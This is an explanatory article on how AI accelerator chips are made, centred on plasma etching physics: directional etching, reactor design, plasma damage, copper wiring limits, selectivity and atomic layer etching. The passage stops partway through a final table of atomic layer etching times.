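# Why Advanced Chips Are Hard to Make: Plasma Etching and the Physical Limits on AI Chip Supply

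## How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a packaged processor for training or running AI models. The package contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of fast memory, which supply them with data. A die is one chip cut from a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across on which a factory makes many chips at once. The factory, or fab, builds the chips by laying down thin films, printing a pattern over each film and removing whatever the pattern leaves exposed. This removal is called etching, and chipmakers etch fine features with plasma, a partly ionised gas. The supply of accelerators, and therefore any forecast of AI computing power in 2030, depends on how fast and how reliably fabs can repeat these steps.

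### Inside the package

Nvidia's Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, is a fair example of the state of the art. Nvidia describes it as two large compute dies joined by a high-speed link in one package, with 336 billion transistors in all and up to 288 GB of memory. Each die measures around 800 mm², according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). That is close to the maximum, because the printing machine exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time and a die has to fit within one rectangle. The rectangle measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², according to Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. A designer who wants more silicon than that has to put dies side by side, as Nvidia did.

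The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connecting them vertically through the silicon. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts eight stacks in each Rubin. Memory makers such as Samsung and SK hynix supply the stacks, each twelve dies high, so two big logic dies need 96 memory dies of 3 GB each. The stacks sit right beside the logic because the processor repeatedly reads a model's weights from memory as it generates text, and distance matters at 22 terabytes per second.

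An accelerator's processor and memory stacks have to be packaged together. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, gives the example of the H100, an earlier Nvidia accelerator. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC packages it with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, another piece of silicon that carries signals between them.

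Nvidia said on 1 December that it ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month (Park, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). At 72 accelerators per rack, 1,000 racks a month require 72,000 accelerators and 576,000 HBM stacks, which contain nearly seven million memory dies.

### One layer, from film to pattern

Each of those dies, logic or memory, goes through the same loop many times. Suppose the fab needs to cut trenches into an insulating film.

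The process starts with deposition, which covers the whole wafer with a film. There are several ways to do this. *How are microchips made?*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on the wafer and leave behind a solid such as silicon dioxide. In physical vapour deposition, the tool vaporises a source material, often a metal, which then condenses on the surface.

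Chipmakers next apply a coat of resist, a light-sensitive film. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer from the Dutch lithography company ASML, describes two types: positive resist, which becomes easier to dissolve when exposed to light, and negative resist, which becomes harder to dissolve. Chipmakers mostly use positive resist because it resolves finer detail.

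The wafer then goes into the lithography machine, which shines light on the resist by way of a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for this one layer. The optics shrink the pattern as they project it onto the wafer. Light bends around small features and blurs them, so engineers distort the mask's pattern to compensate, and it can look quite unlike the pattern it prints. Chipmakers use two kinds of lithography machine for advanced chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines usually work at a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nm and are slower and far more expensive.

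After exposure, the fab bakes the wafer and develops it, washing away the soluble resist. Li classes development as part of etching, but it opens gaps only in the resist and leaves the insulating film underneath whole. The etch itself removes the film exposed in those gaps, while the remaining resist protects the rest. Liquid chemicals can do this, but they etch sideways as readily as downwards and undercut the resist, which made them unsuitable for very small features. The industry began using plasma etching in the 1970s (Oehrlein, Brandstadter and colleagues, 2024, *Future of plasma etching for microelectronics*). Plasma etches mainly downwards and can remove one material much faster than the material next to it.

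After etching the trenches, the fab strips off the leftover resist and cleans the wafer with chemicals, plasmas or sound waves. If a later deposition leaves excess material above the surface, the fab polishes the wafer flat with a chemical slurry. It also checks the wafer with measurement tools at intervals, because a defect costs least when caught early.

Some passes through the loop change the silicon itself. Pure silicon conducts poorly, and a transistor needs regions that conduct in different ways, so the fab adds small amounts of other elements, a process called doping. The usual method is ion implantation, in which a machine fires charged atoms at the wafer while resist protects the areas that should stay unchanged. These passes use the same printing steps as the rest of the loop, but implantation either replaces etching or comes just after it. The fab then removes the resist.

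Most of these operations treat the whole wafer at once, so a fab can afford to make trillions of transistors on it. Exposure is the exception, because the machine exposes one rectangle of the wafer at a time.

### Transistors, then wiring, then the package

A fab builds a chip from the bottom up. It first makes the transistors, in and just above the silicon surface, and then the wires that connect them, in successive layers of metal and insulator. Patel describes the wiring as a set of parallel lines, then a layer of small vertical connections, then another set of lines at right angles to the first. Each connection has to land on the line below it, although the wafer has been through dozens of other operations since the fab printed that line. The industry calls this alignment overlay, and Patel puts the tolerance at about 3 nm.

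The fab adds a protective layer last, with openings for outside contacts. The wafer then usually goes to another facility, where a diamond saw cuts it into dies. Workers there test the dies, package the good ones, and test the packaged chips at extreme temperatures and voltages. Packaging an accelerator also requires HBM, which a memory company makes in a different fab, so the accelerator can't be finished until the HBM arrives.

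### Planar, fin and nanosheet transistors

A transistor is a switch. Current flows between two terminals through a strip of silicon called the channel, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns the current on or off.

In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the wafer's surface and the gate sits on top of it. This design worked for decades, but as gates became shorter, they controlled the channel less well, and current leaked through when the transistor was meant to be off. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* calls this a fundamental limitation of planar scaling. Chipmakers responded by raising the channel into a thin upright wall, or fin, and wrapping the gate over it, so that the gate touches three sides of the channel instead of one. They began using fins with the generation named 22 nm, according to Communications of the ACM, and TSMC followed at 16 nm.

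Designers shrank circuits by cutting the number of fins in each basic cell from three to two, and then towards one. According to imec, the remaining fins had to become taller and thinner to carry enough current. With one fin left, there was little room to shrink the circuit further this way. A nanosheet transistor turns the channel on its side and stacks several of these sheets, with the gate wrapped around all four sides of each. The stack carries more current in the same area of wafer. Semiconductor Engineering notes that N3 is TSMC's last process with fins. TSMC says its nanosheet process, N2, entered volume production in 2025.

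The construction of a nanosheet transistor shows what the third dimension costs. *A Review of the Gate-All-Around Nanosheet FET Process Opportunities* sets out the order of work, and imec fills in the difficult parts:

1. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, each to a precise thickness.
2. It etches the stack into tall, narrow fins and isolates them from one another with trenches.
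3. It builds a dummy gate across each fin to hold the place of the real one.
4. It etches the ends of the silicon-germanium layers sideways, a short and exact distance, and fills the small cavities with insulator. It then grows the two terminals at the ends of the sheets.
5. It removes the dummy gate and etches away the rest of the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets hanging free between their terminals.
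6. It deposits the metal of the real gate around the sheets and into the gaps between them. Those gaps are tiny: in one imec experiment, narrowing them from 13 nm to 7 nm improved performance by 10%.

imec rates the fourth step, the sideways etch and fill, as the most complex part of the flow. A lithography machine can only print from above. It has no way to draw a pattern on the underside of a sheet, so the job of shaping those hidden surfaces falls to etching and deposition. Each move from planar to fin to nanosheet has shifted more of the difficulty onto them, and imec's proposed successor, which stacks two transistors of opposite type on top of each other, would shift more still.

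### How many layers, how many steps

According to Patel, a 3 nm-class logic wafer takes about 70 mask layers, each printed through a mask and then processed, with about 20 using EUV and the rest DUV. The number of EUV layers depends on the version of the process. TSMC's first N3 had about 25, almost double the number in the previous generation, N5, according to SemiAnalysis. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* adds that TSMC printed some of those layers in two exposures, and that a later variant, N3E, relaxed the design to save money.

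Estimates of the total number of steps differ much more. Grunewald and Phenicie write of hundreds, while Li says thousands and Patel "thousands and thousands". They probably define a step differently. The loop above has nine operations, counting cleaning, polishing and measurement, so 70 mask layers would need 630 operations if every layer went through all nine. Some layers skip a few, but many others need extra films and cleans. Hundreds is a reasonable count of the main operations, but an operation such as resist coating is itself a short sequence, and counting the parts separately would easily bring the total into the thousands.

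### What "3 nm" means

Names such as "3 nm", N3 and N2 refer to process nodes, or generations of manufacturing process. The number once stood for a real length. EDACafe (2020), summarising that year's edition of the IRDS, an industry roadmap, describes how that changed. From 1992, the official roadmaps named a node after half the spacing of the tightest metal wires, which had earlier been about equal to the length of a gate. During the 1990s, marketing departments wanted smaller numbers, and companies began to average this figure with the gate length. Some later used the gate length alone.

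Today a process name like "3 nm" doesn't match any dimension on the chip. For TSMC's 3 nm process N3E, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* gives a spacing of 48 nm from one gate to the next, 26 nm from fin to fin, and 23 nm between the tightest metal wires. These spacings barely change at "2 nm". In imec's industry roadmap, as summarized in Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, gates at the N2 generation are still 48 nm apart and wires are 22 nm apart. If the names were lengths, going from 3 to 2 would fit 2.25 times as many transistors into the same area. TSMC puts the increase in chip density at a little over 1.15 times. Tom's Hardware reports that the names on the imec roadmap continue down to "0.3 nm" in 2038, although gate spacing is projected to stop shrinking around 2030.

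Process names also don't compare well across companies. Wong and Plummer point out in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that Intel's 10 nm process was roughly equal to TSMC's 7 nm. Samsung's "3 nm" process used gate-all-around transistors from 2022, according to TrendForce, while TSMC's "3 nm" process kept fin-shaped ones. Within one company, the names are still useful for ranking processes. TSMC's N2 comes after N3, and the company says N2 runs 15% faster or uses 30% less power.

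### Three kinds of limit

People who say that chips are hard to make, or that fabs can't make more of them, may have quite different obstacles in mind.

A physical limit comes from how matter and light behave, and spending more money doesn't remove it. For example, light arrives as separate photons, so the number that lands on a spot a few nanometres wide varies at random. A larger dose of light makes this variation proportionally smaller but takes longer to deliver, so a fab can choose how much to slow down for greater accuracy. IRDS (2023) projects that the dose per exposure will keep rising for this reason, even with better resists.

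An engineering limit is set by what people can currently build. One example is the power of the light source in EUV machines, which Patel says is due to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts. Physics allows the stronger source, but developing it and making it run reliably in a fab takes years.

The third kind of limit comes from investment decisions. Patel says that ASML and its suppliers know how to build more EUV machines but have not tried to expand as fast as they could, because they have lived through the industry's busts and don't expect demand on the scale that AI companies talk about. Chipmakers have similar reasons for caution. Wong and Plummer put the price of a new fab at around $20 billion, and a fab adds its capacity all at once while demand tends to grow gradually, so overcapacity is almost certain to follow for a time. Companies can lift this kind of limit by deciding to invest more,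 but the extra wafers come later because, Patel estimates, a fab takes two to three years to build.

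## Directional etching: why ions and reactive gas must act together

Etching faces physical and engineering limits, many of which come from the need to remove material straight down without widening the gap. Graves, Labelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Science challenges and research opportunities for plasma applications in microelectronics* that chipmakers have no competing technology that could replace plasma for this work. They estimate that 40–45% of all process steps use a plasma in some form, including deposition and the production of EUV light.

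### How straight an etch has to be

Anisotropy measures how far an etch goes downwards and not sideways. The university lecture notes *Etching* (1999) define it as:

A = 1 − (sideways etch rate ÷ downward etch rate)

An etch that goes equally fast sideways and downwards has an anisotropy of 0, and one that goes only downwards has an anisotropy of 1.

Suppose a fab wants to leave a line 20 nm wide after etching 40 nm deep. A mask covers the top of the line, but the etchant also cuts under the mask by 40 × (1 − A) nm on each side, so the top of the line ends up 20 − 80 × (1 − A) nm wide.

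| Anisotropy | Sideways etch on each side | Width left at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 nm | none |
| 0.5 | 20 nm | none |
| 0.75 | 10 nm | none |
| 0.9 | 4 nm | 12 nm |
| 0.95 | 2 nm | 16 nm |
| 0.99 | 0.4 nm | 19.2 nm |

To keep the width within 10% of the target, the fab needs an anisotropy of at least 0.975, which means etching downwards at least 40 times as fast as sideways. The etchant reaches the foot of the line last, so the foot loses less width than the top and the line comes out tapered. On a line 1,000 nm wide, a completely isotropic etch of the same depth would remove only 8% of the width, which is why liquid etching could be used for much larger features.

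### Chemistry alone and force alone

Wet etching, which uses liquid chemicals, usually has an anisotropy close to 0. A few liquids etch some directions of a crystal faster than others, as potassium hydroxide does with silicon, but most materials don't etch this way. Hoyt (2004) said in an MIT lecture that mainstream chip factories still use hydrofluoric acid to clean thin layers of oxide off the wafer, but very rarely use wet etching to make patterns.

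A reactive gas without ions has the same problem. Coburn and Winters at IBM exposed silicon to xenon difluoride (XeF2), a gas that readily gives up its fluorine. The gas removed as much as 700 nm of silicon a minute at room temperature, equally in all directions, with no observable effect on silicon dioxide or silicon nitride. This kind of etch is fast and highly selective, but it can't cut a narrow trench. It suits jobs that need sideways etching, such as removing the silicon-germanium from between nanosheets. These etches have to work without ions, and Oehrlein and colleagues list controlling dimensions in them as an unsolved problem.

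The opposite approach is sputtering, in which ions of an inert gas such as argon knock atoms out of the surface. The ions travel in straight lines, so the etch is directional, and it works on almost any material, including the mask. Hoyt notes that most elements sputter at rates within a factor of two to four of each other, so the mask wears away along with the film. Sputtering is also slow, according to Flamm (1990), in *Mechanisms of silicon etching in fluorine- and chlorine-containing plasmas*, and it tends to carve sloping facets, because it works fastest on surfaces tilted at 40° to 60° to the ions' path. The ejected atoms don't form a gas that pumps can remove, so many stick to the walls of the trench. Oehrlein and colleagues warn that metal deposited this way can short-circuit neighbouring devices.

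### Inside the reactor

*Introduction to Plasma Etching* (Sirard, 2017), a lecture from the toolmaker Lam Research, explains how a plasma etcher produces reactive fragments and energetic ions from the same gas.

The wafer sits on an electrode in a vacuum chamber, and the tool lets in a gas such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF4). The pressure might be 10 millitorr, around a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A generator then applies a voltage that alternates at radio frequency, typically millions of times a second. The gas always contains a few free electrons, and the voltage drives them back and forth. An electron loses very little energy when it bounces off a molecule many thousands of times heavier, so the electrons become thousands of degrees hotter than the gas, which stays near room temperature.

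When a fast electron hits a CF4 molecule, it can break off a fluorine atom. This atom is a radical, a neutral fragment with an unsatisfied chemical bond, and it reacts readily with silicon. Other collisions knock an electron out of a molecule, leaving a positive ion and a new free electron that keeps the process going. Sirard estimates that making the same radicals by heat would require temperatures of 1,000 to 10,000 K, which would burn the resist and melt many of the films.

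Less than 1% of a cold plasma is ionised, according to Dufour (2023) in *From Basics to Frontiers*. *Etching* gives a typical density of 10¹⁵ neutral particles per cubic centimetre, of which 1–10% may be radicals. It gives an ion density of 10⁸ to 10¹² per cubic centimetre, so on these figures radicals outnumber ions by at least ten to one.

The etch gets its direction from the sheath, a layer a few millimetres thick next to the wafer. Electrons move much faster than ions, so more of them reach the surfaces of the chamber at first. Zalm explains that every surface in contact with a plasma therefore becomes negatively charged. The charge repels other electrons and attracts positive ions, which creates a strong electric field across the sheath. An ion that drifts into the sheath accelerates towards the wafer and hits it almost at a right angle.

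Sirard gives typical ion energies of 10 to 40 electronvolts (eV), rising to about 1,000 eV if the tool applies extra voltage to the wafer. Breaking a chemical bond takes a few eV. Radicals have no charge, so the field does not affect them, and they arrive from all angles with less than 1 eV.

Low pressure helps keep the ions on course, because collisions in the sheath would deflect them. Flamm's rule of thumb for slow neutral particles is that the average distance between collisions, in centimetres, is 5 divided by the pressure in millitorr. At 10 millitorr this distance is 5 mm, comparable to the thickness of the sheath. At 100 millitorr it is 0.5 mm, and an ion would probably collide several times while crossing the sheath.

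At the surface, four fluorine atoms combine with one silicon atom to form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that pumps draw out of the chamber. This kind of etching depends on the product evaporating, because any that stays on the surface covers the material underneath and slows or stops the reaction.

### The 1979 experiment

In a reactor, ions and radicals arrive together, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. In 1979 the two IBM researchers separated them by replacing the plasma with XeF2 gas and a beam of argon ions, which they could turn on and off independently. They measured how fast a silicon surface etched, starting with the gas alone, adding the ion beam after a few minutes, and finally shutting off the gas, leaving only the beam on.

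On the plot as redrawn in *Etching*, the gas alone removed roughly 0.5 nm of silicon a minute, and the ions alone removed well under 1 nm. Together they removed between 5 and 6 nm a minute. Sirard describes the combined rate as an order of magnitude higher than the sum of the separate rates. If the two processes were independent, their rates would have added up, so the experiment showed that ion bombardment speeds up the chemical reaction.

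In later measurements, reported in *Ion-enhanced gas-surface chemistry* (1981), a single 1,000 eV argon ion removed as many as 25 silicon atoms when XeF2 was present. Flamm objects to the industry's usual name for the process, reactive ion etching, because it suggests that the ions themselves consume the material, when there are normally far too few ions to do that. Chemical reactions remove most of the material, and the ions determine where those reactions happen quickly.

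Plasma etching is directional because radicals reach both the floor and the walls of a trench, while the ions come straight down and hit mainly the floor. The floor therefore etches at the rate of ions and radicals acting together, and the walls etch at the slow rate of radicals alone.

*Etching* includes a simple model for cases where the reaction needs both:

etch rate = (1/N) ÷ [1/(K × ion flux) + 1/(S × radical flux)]

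A flux is the number of particles that arrive per unit of area each second. K and S describe how effective each kind of particle is, and N is the number of atoms per unit volume of the material. If either flux is zero, so is the etch rate. The supply of radicals limits how much a fab can speed up an etch by adding ions alone. If the two terms in the brackets are equal, for example, doubling the ion flux raises the rate by only a third.

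The model leaves out the etching that radicals do on their own, which can be considerable. Using XeF2 gas alone, Coburn and Winters measured rates more than a thousand times higher than the 0.5 nm a minute in the beam experiment. The rate rose in proportion to the gas pressure, so the beam experiment was probably slower because it used far less gas. The amount of gas also matters in real processes. Flamm lists several silicon etches that cut straight when fluorine is scarce and undercut the mask when there is too much of it.

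Flamm also warns that XeF2 was only a stand-in for the fluorine atoms in a plasma, and that later studies found the two react differently with silicon. The exact rates from 1979 are therefore a poor guide to rates in a production tool. The combined effect of ions and gas is much more general, and chlorine shows it more clearly than fluorine. At ordinary temperatures, chlorine barely etches undoped silicon unless ions are hitting the surface, though it etches aluminium rapidly with or without them.

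### Films on the sidewalls

Even the favourable rates in the 1979 experiment would give an anisotropy of only about 0.91. At that anisotropy, the 20 nm line in the earlier example would shrink to less than 13 nm. Fabs therefore grow a film on the walls during the etch to stop the radicals from attacking them.

One method is to add a fluorocarbon gas. The plasma breaks it into fragments that stick to surfaces and link into a thin polymer film similar to Teflon. The film starts to form on every surface, but ions keep clearing it from the trench floor, where etching continues. Few ions hit the walls, so the film stays there and keeps the fluorine away from the silicon.

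The protective material can also come from the main etching gas, eroded resist or reaction products. When the wafer is cold enough, for instance, silicon chloride evaporates slowly and can build up on the walls. Adding a little oxygen to a chlorine plasma can also protect the walls by forming a skin of silicon oxide.

The slope of the wall depends on the balance between deposition and etching. If the film grows quickly compared with the downward etch, the trench narrows as it deepens. If the film grows more slowly, the walls are closer to vertical, but too little film lets the etch undercut the mask. Hoyt says very small changes in gas flow can alter the angle. In a trench 40 nm deep, a one-degree tilt moves the bottom edge of each wall by 0.7 nm.

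Sometimes the etch has to make an opening smaller than the one in the resist, rather than cut vertical walls at the printed width. In Sirard's example, the opening must be 15 nm smaller, while trench depths and line widths stay uniform to within 2 nm across the wafer.

### Ion energy and ion flux

Ion energy is how hard each ion hits the wafer, and ion flux is how many arrive. *Etching* attributes sputtering damage to the ions' energy, not their density, so an engineer who wants a faster etch with little damage would usually choose many low-energy ions. The simplest reactors, which have two parallel plates with the plasma between them, don't allow that choice because they have only one power source. Turning up the power produces more ions but also increases the voltage across the sheath, so each ion hits harder.

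Reactors with two power sources largely solve this problem. In an inductively coupled reactor, a coil outside the chamber creates a changing magnetic field, which drives the electrons in the gas. Sirard gives a density of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ ions per cubic centimetre for these reactors, compared with 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ for parallel-plate reactors. The coil does little to accelerate ions towards the wafer, so a second generator accelerates them by applying a voltage, called the bias, to the electrode under the wafer. The coil power therefore sets the ion flux and the bias power sets the ion energy, although Oehrlein and colleagues say this separation holds only to a certain extent.

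Fabs still use parallel-plate reactors for insulators such as silicon dioxide, which etch well only under energetic ions. Modern versions combine several frequencies to regain some control. At a low frequency such as 2 MHz, an ion can cross the sheath when the voltage is high or low, so ion energies vary widely and their average is higher. At 60 MHz, the voltage changes too quickly for ions to follow, and their energies are lower and closer together.

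Pulsed power also gives control over timing. The tool switches its generators between power levels, or turns them off, for milliseconds at a time. When the bias is low, radicals still reach the wafer and a film can build up. When the bias rises again, energetic ions clear the floor. Newer tools also shape the voltage within each cycle so more ions arrive with the same energy. These methods use more electricity. Oehrlein and colleagues report that amplifiers capable of complex pulsing can be 20 percentage points less efficient.

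Engineers control the etch rate and the angle of a wall only indirectly, by setting power, pressure and gas flow. Each setting changes several things at once, so they have to find a combination that works. In 2024, Graves and colleagues still listed independent control of particle fluxes and energies among the field's main research questions.

### Damage from the plasma

Energetic ions drive atoms from the gas into the material, mix its upper layers, and can knock atoms in a crystal out of place. Graves and colleagues say that an ion with only a few electronvolts of energy can create a point defect, such as a missing atom, which may spoil a process meant to work on one atomic layer at a time.

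Turning off the bias doesn't bring the energy down that far. By Sirard's figures, an electrically isolated surface sits 10 to 20 volts below the plasma, so ions still strike it with more than 10 eV. The sheath is a physical constraint because one forms wherever a plasma meets a surface, but engineers can try to lower its voltage by designing plasmas with cooler electrons. Doing so has become more important as devices have shrunk, because a damaged layer 1 nm deep matters much more in a film a few nanometres thick.

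Ions also deliver electric charge. Hoyt describes a transistor whose gate is connected to a large conducting pad. The pad collects ions over its whole area, and the current flows to the small gate, where it can tunnel through the thin oxide underneath. If the pad has a thousand times the area of the gate, the current per unit area through the oxide can be a thousand times what the plasma delivers. Some of the charge may remain trapped in the oxide and damage the transistor. This damage, called antenna damage, can happen while the fab is etching something else on the wafer.

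Ultraviolet light from the plasma can damage a material well below the layer that ions reach. Collisions in the plasma excite atoms, which then give off light, some of it in the vacuum ultraviolet, at wavelengths that air absorbs. Dufour reports that this light can penetrate about 100 nm into PET, a common plastic, while ions and radicals stay within roughly the top nanometre.

Some experimental tools reduce the damage by filtering the plasma. In neutral beam etching, for example, a carbon plate with small holes between the plasma and the wafer blocks both ions and ultraviolet light. Others generate the plasma with an electron beam, which produces lower-energy ions. But ions also make an ordinary plasma etch directional, so a fab can't remove them and expect the same trench.

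### Why copper is so difficult

Copper, the usual metal for the wiring on a chip, is hard to etch with fluorine and chlorine plasmas. These plasmas work on silicon because the products are gases. They also work on some metals because the products evaporate readily in a vacuum. Tungsten hexafluoride, for example, boils at 17 °C and titanium tetrachloride at 136 °C. The compounds that copper forms with fluorine and chlorine are not volatile enough, so they stay on the wafer. Ions could knock copper atoms off by sputtering, but much of the metal would land on nearby walls.

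The industry got around the problem about 25 years ago with the damascene process, in which the fab etches trenches into an insulator, fills them with copper and polishes away the excess. The etch then only has to cut the insulator, which it does well.

This solution becomes less attractive as wires get narrower. The fab has to line each trench with a barrier to keep copper atoms from migrating into the insulator, and Oehrlein and colleagues point out that this barrier can't shrink along with the wire. If it took up 2 nm on each side, a 20 nm trench would have room for 16 nm of copper but a 10 nm trench for only 6 nm. Copper's resistance also rises more and more steeply as wires narrow below about 15 nm. The tightest wires in TSMC's N3E repeat every 23 nm, so if the wires and gaps are equally wide, the wires are already narrower than 15 nm.

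Ruthenium is a leading candidate to replace copper in the narrowest wires because fabs can etch it directly. In an oxygen plasma it forms ruthenium tetroxide, which evaporates easily and leaves the metal surface relatively free of oxide. A chipmaker could deposit a flat layer of ruthenium, etch it into wires and fill the gaps with insulator. Researchers are also studying tungsten, molybdenum and niobium, although oxide left on their surfaces can be a problem. Cobalt, iridium and rhodium are about as hard to etch as copper.

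Researchers have found ways to etch copper too, such as with hydrogen plasma, and interest in doing so has revived for the limited task of making small recesses in finished wires. Copper's compounds with chlorine and fluorine have low volatility, but this physical limit rules out only the etches that depend on those compounds. Whether another chemistry can shape millions of narrow wires at an acceptable cost is an engineering question.

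### What remains unknown at the surface

Nearly half a century after the 1979 experiment, researchers still can't fully explain how an ion speeds up the reaction. The ion may damage the crystal, leaving weak spots for the gas to attack. *Ion-induced etching of SiO2* tested this idea on silicon dioxide and found that a damaged lattice did not etch spontaneously, but that mixing by the ions increased the etch rate. The paper favours an explanation called chemical sputtering. Flamm dislikes that term because he thinks it sounds like a mechanism but is too vague to be one. He thinks several effects contribute, and that their importance depends on the gas and the material.

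Computer simulations can follow individual atoms, which experiments on a working plasma can't easily do. The most accurate method calculates forces from quantum mechanics, but it can handle only a few hundred atoms over a few trillionths of a second. In *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching*, An, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on such calculations to simulate larger surfaces for longer. The team, from Seoul National University and the memory maker SK hynix, then simulated bombarding silicon dioxide and silicon nitride with ions containing carbon, hydrogen and fluorine.

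The same ions sometimes etch a surface and sometimes coat it with carbon. Earlier beam experiments had established this, but researchers had competing explanations for it. In simulations, silicon dioxide etched at first because its oxygen carried carbon away as gas. Under some conditions, excess carbon then used up the oxygen near the surface, and a carbon film began to grow. Silicon nitride has no oxygen to remove the carbon, and it acquired a film under every condition simulated. The simulated etch yields and film thicknesses agreed closely with experiments, which is good evidence that the simulations model this part of the process correctly.

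The simulations covered only ions, but a real plasma delivers many more radicals than ions. Oehrlein and colleagues stress that the effects of different particles usually can't be added together, as the 1979 experiment showed with two kinds. Even fully understanding every combination of two or three kinds might not be enough to predict what happens in a production plasma, where many kinds of ions and radicals arrive at once. Engineers still develop most etch processes by trial and error, checking the trenches under a microscope afterwards.

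## Selectivity: removing one material and sparing the next

A perfectly vertical etch can still ruin a device if it carries on into the layer below. Engineers measure this risk by selectivity:

selectivity = etch rate of the material to remove ÷ etch rate of the material to keep

An etch that removes 50 nm of silicon dioxide a minute but 2 nm of silicon nitride has a selectivity of 25, often written 25:1. Selectivity is different from anisotropy, which compares etching in two directions within one material, and an etch can have one without the other. Xenon difluoride gas, for example, is highly selective but not directional, while a beam of argon ions is directional but barely selective.

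An etch also has a different selectivity for each material it touches, including the mask, which wears away as the etch cuts into the film. Etching 100 nm of film with a 20 nm mask requires a selectivity of more than 5:1 against the mask. EUV resist is thin, so fabs often etch the pattern into a tougher film first, called a hard mask, and then use that film to protect the layers below.

### Overetch

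A film doesn't clear everywhere at the same time. Suppose it averages 100 nm thick but ranges from 97 to 103 nm across the wafer, and the etch averages 1 nm per second but runs up to 4% faster or slower in places. The film clears after about 93 seconds where it is thinnest and the etch is fastest, and after about 107 seconds where it is thickest and the etch is slowest.

The fab has to keep etching until the slowest spot clears, and this extra etching is called overetch. In those 14 seconds, the plasma could remove about another 15 nm of film at the fastest spot, but no film is left there, so it etches the layer underneath. If the design can tolerate a loss of only 1 nm from that layer, the selectivity must be at least 15:1. At 5:1 the layer would lose 3 nm, and at 50:1 it would lose 0.3 nm.

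Selectivity and uniformity can each make up for a lack of the other. If the fab halved the variation in this example, a selectivity of about 7.5:1 would be enough. In practice, the fab also adds a safety margin to the etching time, which raises the selectivity required.

### Atomic layer etching

Selectivity usually comes from chemistry, because a gas may react readily with one material and hardly at all with another. Energetic ions tend to reduce it, since they can sputter both. But a continuous plasma etch needs ions to cut straight down, and it delivers them together with the reactive gas. Atomic layer etching (ALE) applies the two in turn. Nayak, Andrianov and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Layer Etching of Aluminum Nitride*, describe the usual cycle:

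1. The tool lets in a reactive gas such as chlorine, often activated by a plasma. The gas bonds to the surface and modifies the top layer of atoms.
2. An inert gas such as argon flushes out whatever has not reacted.
3. The tool bombards the surface with argon ions. They have enough energy to remove the modified layer but too little to sputter the material below.
4. The inert gas flushes out the products, and the cycle starts again.

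Ions make this version directional. In thermal ALE, heat drives the reactions and a second gas usually removes the modified layer. Thermal ALE etches in every direction, including under an overhang, and causes no ion damage. Oehrlein and colleagues date its first experimental results to 2015. They warn that it needs high temperatures, in some cases well above 200 °C, which can make atoms diffuse from one material into the next.

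The cycle gives precise control because its steps are, ideally, self-limiting. Each step stops once the gas has reacted with all the surface it can reach, so more gas or more time makes no difference. Peng, Venugopal and colleagues (2024) tested this on silicon dioxide in *Atomic layer etching of SiO2 using sequential SF6 gas and Ar plasma*. As they increased the dose of gas, the amount removed per cycle rose and then levelled off at 0.14 nm, at about a quarter of their standard dose. A part of the wafer that received twice as much gas as another would therefore lose the same thickness, which reduces the need for overetch.

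The term refers to a small, repeatable thickness, in this case 0.14 nm. That isn't necessarily one layer of atoms, because silicon dioxide on a chip is amorphous and has no regular layers to remove.

A second test of an ALE process is its synergy, the share of the etching that happens only when the steps work in sequence:

synergy = (amount removed per cycle − amount each step removes alone) ÷ amount removed per cycle

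In an ideal process neither step etches anything alone, so the synergy is 100%. Peng and colleagues ran each step without the other and found no etching beyond their measurement error. They put the synergy at about 80% for an older process that alternates a fluorocarbon plasma with argon ions, which chipmakers used in production at the 10 nm node. If such a process removed 0.5 nm per cycle, 0.1 nm would come from steps acting alone, and that part of the etching has no built-in stopping point.

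Real processes also fall short when a step ends before it saturates, since saturation can take a long time. Catherall, Hossain and Minnich (2024), in *Atomic layer etching of SiO2 using sequential exposures*, alternated an aluminium compound with a plasma containing hydrogen and fluorine. The compound converts the surface of the oxide, the plasma adds fluorine, and the next dose of the compound turns the modified layer into gas. The aluminium step needed about 80 seconds to saturate, but their standard recipe used a 51-second step and removed 0.053 nm per cycle instead of the full 0.058 nm. The method of making the film had a much larger effect on the amount removed. Thermally grown oxide lost 0.052 nm per cycle and sputtered oxide 0.238 nm, and the team could not establish why.

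Light from the plasma can also cause unwanted etching. Oehrlein and colleagues describe experiments in which silicon in chlorine-containing plasmas kept etching at a constant rate even when the ion energy was too low for ions to contribute, which they attribute to ultraviolet light. An ALE process that uses such a plasma for its first step could therefore lose silicon before the ion bombardment step begins.

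ALE does not guarantee high selectivity either. Oehrlein and colleagues cite a thermal process that etched germanium-rich silicon-germanium only 10 times as fast as it etched silicon. The two materials are chemically similar, and the roadmap lists achieving selectivities above 100:1 between similar materials as an unsolved problem.

### The cost in time

A process that removes a fraction of a nanometre per cycle needs many cycles. The table shows how long three published processes would take to remove 10 nm. The first two are the silicon dioxide processes above, and the third comes from *Atomic layer etching of niobium nitride using sequential exposures* (2025). The cycle times for the second and third leave out some pumping, purging or gas-settling steps.

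| Process | Removed per cycle | Time per cycle | Cycles for 10 nm | Time for 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide, sulphur hexafluoride and argon plasma | 0.14 nm | 125 s | 72 | 2.5 hours |
| Silicon dioxide, aluminium compound and fluorine-containing plasma | 0.053 nm | at least 70 s | 189 | over 3.5 hours |
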